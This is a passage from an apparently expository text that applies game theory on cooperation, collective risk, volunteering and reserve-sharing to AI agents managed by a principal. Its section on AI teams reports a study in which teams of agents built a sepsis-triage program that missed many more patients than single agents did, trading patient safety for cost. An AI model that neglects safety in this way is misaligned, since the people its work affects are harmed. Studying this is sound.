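Now one agent's reserve is almost empty, and it has a 15% chance of surviving the current round. If it survives, the principal will refill the reserve and its chance of survival will return to the usual 80% per round. The expected loss from defecting drops to 1.5, which is less than the gain. Both agents therefore have an incentive to defect, since the weak one will probably not survive to be punished or to punish the other.

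If the agents see this dangerous round coming, they will also defect in every round before it. Both will defect in the dangerous round, and they are unlikely to cooperate afterwards, so the expected loss from defecting one round earlier is only 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2. That is too small to deter them, and the loss is smaller still in each earlier round. The threat of permanent defection therefore can't sustain cooperation until the danger has passed. If the agents had a 20% chance of getting through the dangerous round, the threat would be just enough in that round, and cooperation could hold throughout. A principal that refills reserves slightly earlier, or more reliably, may thus preserve far more cooperation than the change in survival odds suggests.

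A known end date is the extreme case, because nobody can punish a defection in the last round, and cooperation unravels from there by backward induction. As in the survival game, the unraveling can stop if defecting makes the partner likely to fail. Suppose the pair continues with probability 0.95 if both cooperate, 0.9 if both defect, and 0.2 if one exploits the other. Defecting on a cooperator still gains 2 units, but it lowers the chance of having a partner next round by 0.75. With three rounds of mutual defection still to come, worth 2.71 units in total, the expected loss is 2.03, slightly more than the gain. The agents defect in the last three rounds, but they can cooperate in all the earlier ones without threatening to punish each other.

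Backward induction also assumes that an agent can treat the last round differently from the others. *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) analyses players who follow grim trigger with one fixed probability at every point in the game. A player who slightly lowers this probability is as likely to defect early as late, and an early defection brings many rounds of punishment. Under this solution concept, full cooperation can be sustained in a game known to end after *H* rounds if (*H* − 1)(*R* − *P*) ≥ 2(*T* − *R*), which for the example payoffs means three rounds or more. The concept may suit agents whose training gives them a stable disposition to cooperate, but an agent that counts the remaining rounds can do better by defecting in the last one.

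People don't follow backward induction closely. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they behave much the same in long games with a known end as in games without one, except in the last few rounds. One explanation is that cooperating for a while can be rational for a player who slightly doubts that the partner will always defect. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) describes earlier evidence on whether cooperation falls with experience as inconclusive. It also finds that, contrary to the theory, the payoffs and length of the game affect how much people cooperate at first.

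### Threats to let a partner fail

An agent might make the harsher threat of withholding help when a partner that has defected is about to run out of compute. The threat is credible only if the agent would prefer to carry it out when the time comes. Game theorists call an equilibrium subgame perfect if the strategies are still best replies from every point the game could reach, including points the players never expected to reach.

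Suppose *δ* is 0.8, an agent without a partner earns nothing, and saving the partner uses up 4 units of the agent's payoff. Even if both defect forever afterward, keeping the partner is worth 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 units, so the agent does better by saving it. If they return to cooperating, keeping the partner is worth 15 units. A partner that understands this can defect without fearing that the other agent will let it fail.

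Barclay (2025), in *Partner choice increases observed reciprocity-based cooperation but decreases unobserved stake-based cooperation*, gives the general rule. If an agent gives up *c* to provide its partner with *b*, and the relationship continues with probability *w*, the agent benefits from saving a cooperative partner whenever doing so means giving up less than (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*). If the agent has probability *f* of finding an equally good replacement, its stake in the old partner is multiplied by 1 − *f*. With an 80% chance of a replacement, the 15 units become 3 and the 5 become 1, so the agent would now let the partner fail.

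Replacements therefore make the threat credible, but they also leave honest partners less protected. Barclay finds that agents help less when nobody is watching if they can choose a new partner. They usually help more in front of potential partners, provided that those observers are likely enough to treat a refusal to help as a defection. A principal that can start a new instance at any time puts its agents in this position, and might do better to log who helped whom, or to fine defectors without removing anyone's partner.

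The folk theorem can break down if a survivor gains from a partner's failure, instead of losing as in the cases so far. *When Does Predation Dominate Collusion?* (Wiseman, 2017) studies firms that can go permanently bankrupt and whose financial strength changes at random. A firm can start a price war, which ends when either it or all its rivals are bankrupt. A firm that is about to leave the market can't reward or punish anyone later. A strong firm also can't rely on a weak rival's promise of a larger share, because the rival will break that promise once it becomes stronger. The strong firm therefore starts a price war while it has the advantage.

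Wiseman proves that two very patient firms can't keep cooperating if a firm's best chance of winning a price war, multiplied by the profit of a sole survivor, exceeds half of what the two could earn together. If a sole survivor would earn as much as both together, any chance above 50% is enough. If the two together would earn one and a half times as much as a sole survivor, the chance has to be above 75%. If they would earn twice as much, as in his example of two firms that each serve their own half of a market, no chance is high enough and cooperation can last. By analogy, two agents that draw on the same pool of work have a reason to ruin each other that agents with separate tasks lack.

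Patience helps cooperation in the standard condition but can harm it here, because a patient firm gives more weight to the years it would have the market to itself. The possibility of new competitors can help cooperation. A newcomer may risk a price war against one firm but not against several, so each firm has a reason to keep its partners in business.

Such firms are also limited to milder threats. In *Firms not only produce and collude…. They kill each other…*, Beviá, Corchón and Yasuda prove a modified folk theorem in which no firm bankrupts itself to punish another. With two very patient firms and a technical condition, an equilibrium can include only outcomes in which neither firm could ruin the other without also ruining itself. More outcomes are possible with three firms, because no firm gains by eliminating a rival if the remaining two would then compete fiercely.

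All these results require failures to be permanent. Wiseman mentions a railroad cartel of the 1880s in which courts relieved bankrupt companies of most of their fixed costs, so a price war couldn't drive them out. If no firm can force another out, the ordinary folk theorem applies again. Restoring failed AI agents should have a similar effect, as long as a restored agent remembers who defected. Reliable restarts may therefore help preserve reciprocity, even though they weaken the incentive to cooperate in the survival game.

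### Whether harsh conditions help cooperation

Biologists disagree about whether harsh conditions encourage cooperation. Shen and Rubenstein (2026) note in *Climate, cooperation and social evolution* that animals raise young cooperatively both in harsh, unpredictable environments and in stable, benign ones. When cooperation depends on reciprocity alone, a danger that affects everyone equally can only weaken it. If the continuation probability falls from 0.6 to 0.45 whatever the agents do, the threat of permanent defection no longer deters defection. Harshness can help only if it changes the relative payoffs of cooperating and defecting.

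*High cost of survival promotes the evolution of cooperation* models a game in which each player incurs a survival cost every round and leaves if its payoff doesn't cover that cost. Players either always cooperate or always defect, so there is no reciprocity. The simulation pairs up 1,000 agents for at most four rounds per generation, with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1 for *T*, *R*, *P* and *S*. Agents with higher payoffs have more offspring, and 30% of agents cooperate at the start.

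At a cost of 1, exploited cooperators just survive, so a defector can take 4 units from the same victim in each of four rounds. It earns 16 before costs, while two cooperators earn 12 each, and defectors take over the population. At a cost of 2, an exploited cooperator drops out after one round, so the defector gets only 4 units, and two defectors earn just enough to cover their costs. Defectors do better at first, but cooperators soon become the majority. If the cost were above 3, even two cooperators would fail after the first round, and defecting would again be the better strategy. The title's "high cost" is therefore an intermediate one, which cooperators can cover when they play each other but not when they are exploited.

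The result also requires that a defector can't replace its victim. If it met a new cooperator every round, it would collect 16 units and lose only 2 each time. A system that automatically replaces each exploited AI instance could therefore remove the effect that protects cooperation in this model. A population of defectors is also stable, because a lone cooperator among them fails in its first round. Under this rule, cooperation can persist once it is common, but a few cooperators may not be able to start it.

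Smaldino, Schank and McElreath (2013), in *Increased Costs of Cooperation Help Cooperators in the Long Run*, simulate agents that interact with others nearby and pay a cost of living. In the short run, a higher cost helps defectors against cooperators, because an exploited agent that loses resources may die. In the long run it helps cooperators, because only groups with enough of them survive. The reversal depends on cooperators being clustered together and on groups being able to die out. A team may show only the short-run effect if its members are constantly reshuffled or its principal keeps it running whatever happens.

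In *By-product mutualism and the ambiguous effects of harsher environments* (De Jaegher and Hoyer, 2016), the effect of harsher conditions depends on the kind of harshness. Two players produce something together, or defend something against random attacks. Harsher conditions make the players' efforts more dependent on each other, or the attacks more numerous. This gives an agent less reason to abandon a cooperating partner (the "boomerang effect"), but it can also give an agent less reason to start cooperating alone (the "sucker effect").

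Harsher conditions can raise or lower the value of contributing, depending on whether the partner contributes. In a small example, two agents split their output equally, and each gets 10 if both contribute and 0 if neither does. If only one contributes, each gets 5 in mild conditions and 2 in harsh ones. Harsh conditions therefore reduce an agent's gain from contributing alone from 5 to 2, but increase its gain from joining a partner that already contributes from 5 to 8.

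| Cost of contributing | Mild conditions | Harsh conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Prisoner's Dilemma: neither contributes | Stag Hunt: both or neither |
| 4 | Harmony Game: both contribute | Stag Hunt: both or neither |

When contributing is expensive, harsher conditions make cooperation possible. When it is cheap, they put at risk cooperation that was certain before.

Both effects can reverse if the agents benefit unequally. Suppose one agent gets 80% of the same total output and the other gets 20%. If contributing costs 6, the agent with the larger share contributes alone in mild conditions, and neither contributes in harsh ones. If contributing costs 3, that agent still contributes alone in mild conditions, but both contribute in harsh ones, because the agent with the smaller share then gets 3.2 from its own effort instead of 2.

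## Solving the game for a larger group

With two agents, each one's choice usually affects whether the other survives. In a larger group, an agent's effort may make no difference, because the others have already done enough or will never do enough.

### The collective-risk game

In the collective-risk game, everyone loses what they have left with probability *r* unless the group's total contributions reach a threshold. Suppose six agents, each with a reserve of 40 units of compute, run on one server with a fault that takes 120 units to repair. If they contribute less than that, the server crashes with probability *r* and wipes out whatever they kept. They don't get their contributions back, whether or not they reach 120 units. In the fair version of gambler's ruin, an agent's chance of reaching safety is proportional to its reserve, so the units it keeps can represent its chance of survival.

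| What happens | Agent's expected units at *r* = 0.9 | At *r* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All six contribute 20 | 20 | 20 |
| The agent contributes nothing, the others 20 each | 4 | 36 |
| Nobody contributes | 4 | 36 |
| The agent contributes 20, the others nothing | 2 | 18 |

At *r* = 0.9 there is an equilibrium in which everyone contributes 20 and another in which nobody contributes. An agent that stops contributing in the first drops from 20 to 4, and one that starts contributing alone in the second drops from 4 to 2. At *r* = 0.1 the only equilibrium is for nobody to contribute, which is also the team optimum.

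A repair can succeed in equilibrium even if the agents contribute unequally. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham et al., 2026) proves that for *r* below 1, any contributions that total exactly 120 units form an equilibrium as long as no agent gives more than 40*r* units. At *r* = 0.9, for example, three agents could give 36 each, a fourth 12 and the other two nothing. Equilibria with a repair exist only if *r* is at least 0.5, and above that value the repair is also better for the group.

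Milinski and colleagues (2008), in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, ran this game with students in groups of six. Each student had 40 euros and could give 0, 2 or 4 euros in each of ten rounds. When the risk was 90%, five of ten groups reached the target of 120 euros and the others narrowly missed it. At 50% one group in ten succeeded, and at 10% none did. People responded to the risk, but even at 90% half the groups failed, although success would have left each member much better off.

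Huynh and colleagues gave the same game to five AI models, in groups of six copies of one model. Four of the five contributed about 20 units each at every positive level of risk, and four contributed even when there was no risk. Several could identify which choice paid better at a given risk, but hardly changed what they gave. High contributions in such a group are therefore weak evidence that the agents are responding to the danger. When the instructions stated that only the agent's own payoff mattered, one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, gave little at low risk and its fair share at high risk. Groups that give exactly their fair share are also fragile. In mixed groups, one agent that stopped contributing in the last round often caused the group to fail.

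Santos and Pacheco (2011), in *Risk of collective failure provides an escape from the tragedy of the commons*, study which outcome a population reaches if its members copy whoever is doing better. At least *M* members of each group of *N* must give up a fraction *c* of what they have, or everyone loses the rest with probability *r*. One agent's contribution changes the result only if exactly *M* − 1 others contribute. If a share *x* of the population contributes, contributing therefore pays when

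*r* × (*N* − 1 choose *M* − 1) × *x*^(*M* − 1) × (1 − *x*)^(*N* − *M*) > *c*.

For groups of six that need three contributors, with *c* = 0.1 and *r* = 1, contributing pays better than free-riding when *x* is between 12% and 74%. If fewer than 12% contribute, groups rarely reach the threshold and contributors die out. If more do, their share moves towards 74%, where the two strategies pay equally well. At *r* = 0.5 the range shrinks to between 20% and 63%, and below about 0.29 it disappears. In a small population, random errors can push the share of contributors above the lower end of the range, so when the risk is high, contributors are in the majority most of the time.

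Cooperation is harder in larger groups because each member's contribution is less likely to be decisive. If half the group has to contribute and *c* is 0.1, then under the formula the risk must exceed 0.29 in groups of six, 0.42 in groups of 12 and 0.86 in groups of 48. If the job can be divided, a principal may therefore get more cooperation from several small teams, each with its own target, than from one large team.

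The agents also need to know the threshold. In the experiments of *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, groups that knew the threshold almost always avoided the disaster, even if they were unsure how bad it would be. When groups didn't know the threshold, cooperation collapsed. The server example shows why. Suppose *r* is 0.9 and the repair is equally likely to need any amount from 0 to 240 units. No contribution is decisive any more, and each unit only makes a crash slightly less likely. In the only equilibrium, each agent gives 1.9 units and the server has a 14% chance of surviving. The team would do best if each agent gave 17.8 units, which would give the server a 50% chance.

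### Who does the work

Some systems have no threshold, and more effort makes them more reliable. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* distinguishes three cases. Reliability may depend on the sum of everyone's efforts, as when agents search different parts of a log for errors. It may depend on the lowest effort (weakest link), as when each agent guards one password and an attacker needs only one. Or it may depend on the highest effort (best shot), as when several agents try to fix the same bug and the team uses the best fix.

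Suppose effort *x* keeps a system running with probability 1 − e^(−*x*), and each unit of effort lowers an agent's payoff by 1. A working system adds 10 to agent A's payoff and 5 to agent B's. An agent working alone stops adding effort when more would lower its payoff, which happens at 90% reliability for A and 80% for B.

| Reliability depends on | Who works in equilibrium | Reliability | Team optimum |
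|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | A works, B free-rides | 90% | 93% |
| Lowest effort | both, equally | at most 80% | 87% |
| Highest effort | one works, the other free-rides | 90% or 80% | 93% |

When the outcome depends on total effort, A will make up any shortfall below 90%, so B has no reason to contribute. In the weakest-link case, effort beyond the partner's is wasted, so each agent matches the other up to its own limit. B cares less and has the lower limit. Any equal effort up to that limit is an equilibrium, including no effort at all.

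Varian treats best shot like total effort, with A doing the work, but the example has another equilibrium in which B works up to 80%. A then leaves the work to B, because it gets 8 by free-riding and only 6.7 by doing a better job itself. A can get the same result under total effort by moving first and visibly doing nothing. To prevent this, Varian recommends that the agent with less to gain move first.

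When reliability depends on total effort, ten agents that each value the system at 10 still stop at 90% reliability, although the team optimum rises to 99%. In the weakest-link case, the best equilibrium for identical agents is the team optimum, however many there are. If their costs differ, each new agent may be the least willing one, so a larger system tends to be less reliable.

Fines can close the gap. Under total effort, fining A 5 if the system fails, the same amount B would lose, makes A work up to 93%. Varian shows that a negligence rule works better in the weakest-link case, with an agent paying only if its effort was below a set standard.

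### The volunteer's dilemma

If one agent's effort is enough and each agent either acts or doesn't, the best-shot game becomes the volunteer's dilemma, which Diekmann analysed in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985). Each of *N* agents loses *a* if nobody acts, and an agent that acts loses *c*, which is less than *a*. For example, any one of several agents could use part of its reserve to report a fault that would otherwise stop them all.

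Suppose every agent stays idle with probability *g*. An agent that acts loses *c* for certain. An agent that stays idle loses *a* only if all the others are idle too, so its expected loss is *a* × *g*^(*N* − 1). In the symmetric equilibrium the two are equal:

*g* = (*c*/*a*)^(1/(*N* − 1)), and the chance that nobody acts is *g*^*N* = (*c*/*a*) × *g*.

If *c* is a fifth of *a*, this gives:

| Number of agents | Chance that a given agent acts | Chance that nobody acts |
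|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| 50 | 0.03 | 0.19 |

An agent is indifferent between acting and staying idle only if the chance that all the others stay idle is 0.2, whatever the size of the group. Each agent is more likely to stay idle in a larger group, so the chance that everyone is idle rises towards 0.2 as the group grows. Each agent's expected loss is always *c*, the same as if it acted every time. A group of ten therefore loses 10*c* on average, but would lose only *c* if one agent reliably volunteered.

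*Cooperation as a volunteer's dilemma and the strategy of conflict* points out that agents are more likely to act when the danger is greater. If *a* doubles, the chance that none of ten agents acts falls from 17% to 8%. But each agent's expected loss is still *c*, because the disaster is worse when it does happen.

A shared goal helps more but doesn't fully solve the problem. *The volunteer's dilemma and the optimal size of a social group* (Archetti, 2009) extends the model to relatives, who partly count one another's losses as their own. If ten agents count every colleague's loss fully, the formula gives a 1.3% chance that nobody acts. Ten copies that can't communicate or tell each other apart can't do better than this, and on average three or four of them act when one would be enough. Archetti suggests that members take turns, or that the one who would lose least by volunteering does so,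 but both require coordination.

The model's predictions about group size depend on effort being all or nothing. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) shows that if the chance of success rises gradually with effort, adding players can either help or hurt. Experiments with people haven't confirmed the prediction that larger groups are less likely to have at least one volunteer.

### Diffusion of responsibility in AI teams

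Diekmann connected the dilemma with diffusion of responsibility, in which each bystander leaves an emergency to the others. *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that teams of AI agents pursue business goals better than single agents but respect ethical and safety goals less. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether diffusion of responsibility explains this difference.

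The study compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight coders, all running the same model. In the main task, the agents built a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 per patient and discharge cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000. Meeting both targets was impossible, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. There were about 30 runs for each combination of model and team design.

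Programs built by teams of Claude Mythos Preview caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than those built by the same model alone. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. But in a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A model's results on one task don't predict how its teams will behave on another.

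Another model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it missed patients, and tried to fix it. Agents did all three less often in teams. The table shows the average improvement over the plain team across all five models, and how much of it these behaviours statistically account for.

| Arrangement in the sepsis task | Extra cases caught (percentage points) | Share accounted for |
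|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 (not statistically significant) | 74% |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15 | 6% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 | 76% |
| Team with both a specification and a lead | 32 | 62% |

The safety lead was a coder responsible for the whole system and allowed to change anyone's code. Combining the lead with the written specification was the only remedy that worked reliably on this task, and the most reliable one for the recommender. Having agents review each other's work didn't close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Neither did telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the whole system's safety.

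These remedies fit the volunteer's dilemma well. Naming a lead picks out one volunteer, while making every coder responsible leaves all eight in the same position as before. Other parts of the study fit less well. The coders often never found out about the danger, whereas players in the volunteer's dilemma know about it from the start. The coders may also have been following instructions to stick to their own module rather than saving themselves effort. The study doesn't vary team size, so it can't test the formula for *g*. On the recommender task, the three behaviours account for only 16% of the gap between teams and single agents, which isn't statistically significant. Diffusion of responsibility therefore explains the sepsis result well, but it isn't yet a general explanation.

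### Choosing between equilibria

The volunteer's dilemma has one equilibrium for each possible volunteer, and any of them would suit the team. Other games have a good equilibrium and a bad one. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed two ways to predict which equilibrium players will reach. An equilibrium is payoff dominant if every player does at least as well in it as in any other equilibrium, and some do better. In a symmetric game with two players and two strategies, an equilibrium is risk dominant if its strategy does better against a partner that is equally likely to choose either strategy.

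Payoff dominance and risk dominance can select different equilibria. In the Stag Hunt from the first section, two cooperators each survive a round with probability 0.99, a cooperator with a defecting partner survives with probability 0.94, and a defector always survives with probability 0.97. Mutual cooperation is payoff dominant. But with a partner equally likely to cooperate or defect, an agent survives with probability 0.965 if it cooperates and 0.97 if it defects, so mutual defection is risk dominant. An agent should cooperate only if it is more than 60% sure that its partner will.

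The risk of being shut down can greatly increase how sure an agent must be of its partner before it joins. Suppose two agents earn 10 units each from a joint task and 6 each from separate work, while an agent that starts the joint task alone earns 4. An agent does better by joining if it is more than 33% sure that its partner will too. Now suppose starting alone also ends the agent's run, which would otherwise earn it another 20 units later. The payoffs become 30, 26 and 4, and the agent has to be 85% sure. If the later work is worth 100 units, it has to be 96% sure. The joint task is payoff dominant in every case, but an agent with more to lose has more reason to work separately. A principal can bring the threshold back down to 33% by saving the agent's state, so that it can resume after a failed attempt and still do the later work.

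High stakes have the opposite effect when keeping a reserve is riskier than contributing it. In the collective-risk game, contributing 20 units is the better choice if the chance that all five others do the same is above (1 − *r*)/*r*. This threshold is 67% at *r* = 0.6 but only 11% at *r* = 0.9, because an agent that keeps its reserve will probably lose it anyway. The agent still needs a good deal of trust in the others at *r* = 0.9, since all five have to contribute. If they decide independently, each must be at least 64% likely to do so. In a group of 20 where everyone's fair share is needed, each of the others must be at least 89% likely to contribute.

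How agents learn also affects which equilibrium they reach. In models where players choose the best reply except for rare mistakes, they spend nearly all their time in the risk-dominant equilibrium. Players who copy successful players may reach the payoff-dominant equilibrium instead.

### Selection between groups

Copying the most successful agents is risky in a different way, because free-riders often do best within their own group. Huynh and colleagues show that in a collective-risk group, a member who contributes less always has a higher expected payoff than one who contributes more, whether or not the group succeeds, as long as disaster isn't certain. When they simulated imitation within a single group of six, the model that contributed least took over and the group succeeded less often. In a randomly mixed population of 30, a model that contributed exactly its fair share did best at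 moderate and high risk.

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, found that a larger population doesn't produce cooperation by itself. For collective-risk and similar games, they had three AI models write some selfish strategies and some meant to serve the group. They then simulated a population of 512 users who copied higher earners. When the games had large groups, selfish strategies came to dominate and welfare was low.

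Cooperation is more likely to survive if groups compete. *Promotion of Cooperation by Selective Group Extinction* (Böttcher and Nagler, 2016) divides a population into *m* groups of up to *n* members. Within each group, a cooperator gives up *c* to give a partner *b*, and members with higher payoffs have more offspring. When a group grows too large, it sometimes splits, and another group dies out to make room.

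If splits are rare, selection is weak and nobody migrates, natural selection favours cooperation when *b*/*c* is above 1 + *n*/(2*m* − 3), provided that less successful groups are more likely to die out. If groups die out at random, the ratio has to be above 1 + *n*/(*m* − 2). For ten groups of ten, the thresholds are 1.59 and 2.25. For four groups of ten, they are 3 and 6. Migration removes much of cooperation's advantage, because a single defector who moves into a cooperative group can take it over. If an offspring is as likely to migrate as an oversized group is to split, the threshold for ten groups of ten rises from 1.59 to 2.18.

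Group survival also can't create cooperation among members who have nothing in common. In a model by Frank (2010), in *Demography and the tragedy of the commons*, let *ρ* measure how closely the behaviour of group members is associated, usually because they are related. If cooperating raises only the group's current output, the level of cooperation that evolves, on a scale from 0 to 1, is *ρ*. If it also raises the group's later survival, with strength *γ*, the level becomes

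*ρ* + *ργ*(1 − *ρ*)/(1 + *ργ*).

Cooperation rises from 0.10 to 0.25 when *ρ* = 0.1 and *γ* = 2, but it stays at zero when *ρ* = 0, however much the group's survival depends on it.

Replacing failed AI teams resembles group extinction only if the new team inherits something from the successful ones, such as their instructions or fine-tuning. Restarting a failed team with the same model and prompt involves no selection. If the principal copies the configuration of its best teams, group selection is helped in one way, because instances of one model tend to behave alike. Huynh and colleagues cite a study in which evolving prompts collapsed into defection under selection between individuals but stayed cooperative under selection between groups. The principal therefore has to judge teams by their joint results. If it picks the highest-scoring agents and spreads copies of them across its teams,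 it rewards free-riding and adds the migration that lets free-riders spread.

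## Sharing reserves so that fewer agents fail

In the collective-risk game, agents give up part of their reserves to prevent a disaster that threatens all of them. Agents can also give reserves directly to another agent that is running out, which economists call risk pooling. Pooling can save agents that would have failed alone, but it can also make a healthy agent fail along with a weak one.

### Two agents and one pool

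Suppose two agents each receive either 0 or 2 units of compute, independently and with equal probability, and each needs 1 unit to survive the round. Without sharing, each survives with probability 0.5, so on average one of the two survives. If they share equally, both survive unless both receive 0, and the average rises to 1.5.

Now suppose each agent needs 1.5 units. One draw of 2 units is no longer enough for two agents, because splitting it leaves each with 1 and both fail. They survive only if both drew 2, so the average falls to 0.5.

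| Units each agent needs | Arrangement | Expected survivors | Both survive | At least one survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No sharing | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 1 | Equal sharing | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1.5 | No sharing | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 1.5 | Equal sharing | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With equal sharing, the agents all survive or all fail. A principal that needs only one survivor therefore gains nothing from sharing when they all survive and loses a great deal when they all fail.

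In a large group, equal sharing gives every agent close to the average, which here is 1 unit. Nearly all survive if they each need slightly less than that, and nearly all fail if they each need slightly more. A safer rule is for agents to give away only what they don't need. This never causes the giver to fail, but it can't cover a general shortage.

Kochocki (2026), in *Threshold Resource Redistribution in Spatially-Structured Kinship Networks*, works out how far this safer rule can go. Each agent needs 1 unit and draws a random whole number of units with mean *μ* (from a Poisson distribution, a standard model for random counts). Each agent can give away a fraction *ρ* of its excess. The share of needy agents that a large group can save is then

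*ρ*(*μ* − 1 + e^(−*μ*))/e^(−*μ*), or 1 if that is smaller.

The share of needy agents saved is the excess on offer divided by the total shortfall. Agents need to offer 31% of their excess to save everyone at *μ* = 1.5, but at *μ* = 0.8 even offering all of it saves only 55% of the needy.

The formula assumes that any agent can help any other. Kochocki's version for networks gives about 32% at *μ* = 1.5, instead of 100%, if ten agents can exchange only with one central agent. The central agent keeps what it needs and offers the rest. It almost always survives, because it can ask all ten for help. A team whose workers can get compute only from a coordinating agent might have the same weakness.

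### Rules for sharing

Suppose three agents have 16, 7 and 2 units, and each needs 10 to get through the round. They have 25 units in total, enough for two of them.

| Rule | What happens | Survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Equal division | Each gets 8.3 units | 0 |
| Gifts on request, neediest agent asks first | The agent with 2 gets the 6 spare units and still fails | 1 |
| Gifts on request, agent with 7 asks first | It gets the 3 units it needs | 2 |
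| Loans | As with gifts, but an agent with an overdue debt gets nothing | 1 or 2 |
| Priority to agents that can still be saved | The agent with 7 gets 3 units | 2 |

The last rule covers the shortfalls from smallest to largest and stops when the remaining spare units can't cover the next one. This saves as many agents as possible in that round. Helping the agent nearest to failure worked well in Aldous's problem because help arrived gradually, but here a gift that doesn't cover the whole shortfall is wasted.

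In *Node Survival in Networks under Correlated Attacks*, Hao, Armbruster and Hütt (2015) simulate a simple rule that also avoids such waste. Under this rule, an agent that can't meet a request in full gives nothing. The agent with 16 units would refuse the request for 8 and still have enough for the request for 3.

Equal division does better if agents use it only in an emergency and can recover afterwards. In De Bruyne and colleagues' model, each agent's wealth changes at random, and an agent gives its partner half of what it has whenever the partner's wealth reaches zero. When a lone agent has a 50% chance of still running, the sharing pair has a 66% chance. Without sharing, there would be a 25% chance that both agents were still running and a 75% chance that at least one was.

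Agents can also split each loss as soon as it occurs, whether or not anyone is in trouble. Suppose two agents each hold a reserve of 5 units. Their losses follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1 unit, and each agent's income exceeds its average losses by 40%. An agent on its own has a 17% chance of eventually running out. If the two split every loss equally, each agent's chance falls to 4%, because it now has twice as many losses of half the size. An agent that starts with no reserve has a 71% chance of running out with or without splitting.

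*Linear Risk Sharing in Community-Based Insurance* (Denuit, Flores-Contró and Robert, 2026) proves that splitting losses in fixed proportions never raises any member's chance of ruin if three conditions hold. The members' losses must follow the same distribution apart from their scale, sharing must leave each member's average burden unchanged, and each payment must stay within a limit set for the member making it. Otherwise, some members can be worse off. The model also assumes that members keep paying their share after their own reserves run out, so it may overstate the benefit for agents that stop at that point.

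### Herd-sharing among the Maasai

The best-studied comparison of gifts and loans comes from Maasai herders in East Africa, who use both. In a partnership called *osotua*, a herder asks for cattle only when in need, and the partner gives whatever they can spare without falling into need themselves. Nobody keeps accounts, whereas under *esile*, which means debt, the recipient has to repay.

Aktipis, de Aguiar and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperation in an Uncertain World*, simulated pairs of herders who follow these rules. Each starts with 70 cattle and needs 64. Herds grow by an average of 3.4% a year, but in any year a herd has a 10% chance of a loss that averages 30%. A herder who stays below 64 for two years in a row drops out. Cronk, Aktipis and colleagues (2019), in *Common knowledge promotes risk pooling in an experimental economic game*, give the percentage of herders who survive 50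 years:

| Herder's rule | Partner gives by need | Partner lends |
|---|---|---|
| Give by need | 30% | 23% |
| Lend | 29.5% | 25% |

Cronk and colleagues interpret this as a Stag Hunt, in which mutual giving and mutual lending are both equilibria but mutual giving is better. However, lending is risk dominant, because a herder should give by need only if it is more than 80% sure that its partner will too. Giving to a giver also beats lending to one by only half a point, which is about the sampling error expected from 10,000 simulated pairs. If lending to a giver were actually better, the game would be a Prisoner's Dilemma. The five-point advantage of mutual giving over mutual lending is much less likely to be due to sampling error.

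Giving by need also makes partners' survival times more closely correlated. The correlation was 0.54 with gifts, 0.40 with loans and about zero without transfers. Giving by need had an advantage over lending only when herders granted at least 80% of the requests they could safely meet.

Loans do worse than need-based transfers because lenders cut off partners who can't repay, including some who might have recovered and helped them later. Campennì, Cronk and Aktipis (2021), in *Need-Based Transfers Enhance Resilience to Shocks*, simulated networks of 30 to 100 herders in which a lender refuses further help after five years without repayment. Campennì and colleagues found no conditions in which lending was reliably better, but they suggest that lending suits predictable needs, where partners can take turns and replace one who doesn't reciprocate.

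People can learn quite easily to give according to need. Cronk and colleagues had 198 students play a two-person game in which a player who stayed below a threshold for three periods was eliminated. Students who had first read about need-based sharing, among either the Maasai or American ranchers, gave more and were less concerned about repayment. The comparison group read nothing, so reading any text at all might explain part of the difference.

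### A network of agents that earn and spend

In these simulations, herds grow on average. Lanchier and Reed (2017), in *The role of cooperation in spatially explicit economical systems*, study cases where some agents, or the whole group, spend more than they earn. Each agent in a network spends an average of one coin per unit of time and earns at its own rate. An agent that has to spend a coin when it has none fails permanently. Under perfect cooperation, an agent with at least two more coins than a neighbour immediately gives that neighbour one.

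Suppose two agents start with 10 coins each, and one earns 0.9 coins per unit of time while the other earns 1.3. Without sharing, the first is certain to fail eventually, and the second survives forever with probability 0.94. With perfect cooperation, both survive forever with probability at least 0.85, because together they earn more than they spend.

If the first agent earns only 0.5, the pair loses coins on average. The weaker agent then fails with or without sharing, but sharing drains the stronger agent's coins before that happens and cuts its chance of surviving forever from 0.94 to below 0.2. A larger starting stock doesn't help the sharing pair, since both agents are nearly out of coins by the time one of them fails.

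Lanchier and Reed prove some general results and conjecture others:

| Group's average earnings | Proved | Conjectured |
|---|---|---|
| More than it spends | With a large enough starting stock, perfect cooperation gives at least as high a chance that everyone survives as no cooperation | The same for any starting stock |
| Less than it spends | For two agents, one of which earns more than it spends, perfect cooperation lowers the expected number of survivors | The same for larger groups in which everyone can exchange with everyone |

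They also prove that if agents on an infinite line earn less than they spend on average, at least a fixed share of them eventually fails, however large their starting stock and however much they cooperate. A principal should therefore compare the group's income with its spending before letting agents pool reserves, and perhaps cap the total help any one agent can draw.

### When a well-stocked agent will help

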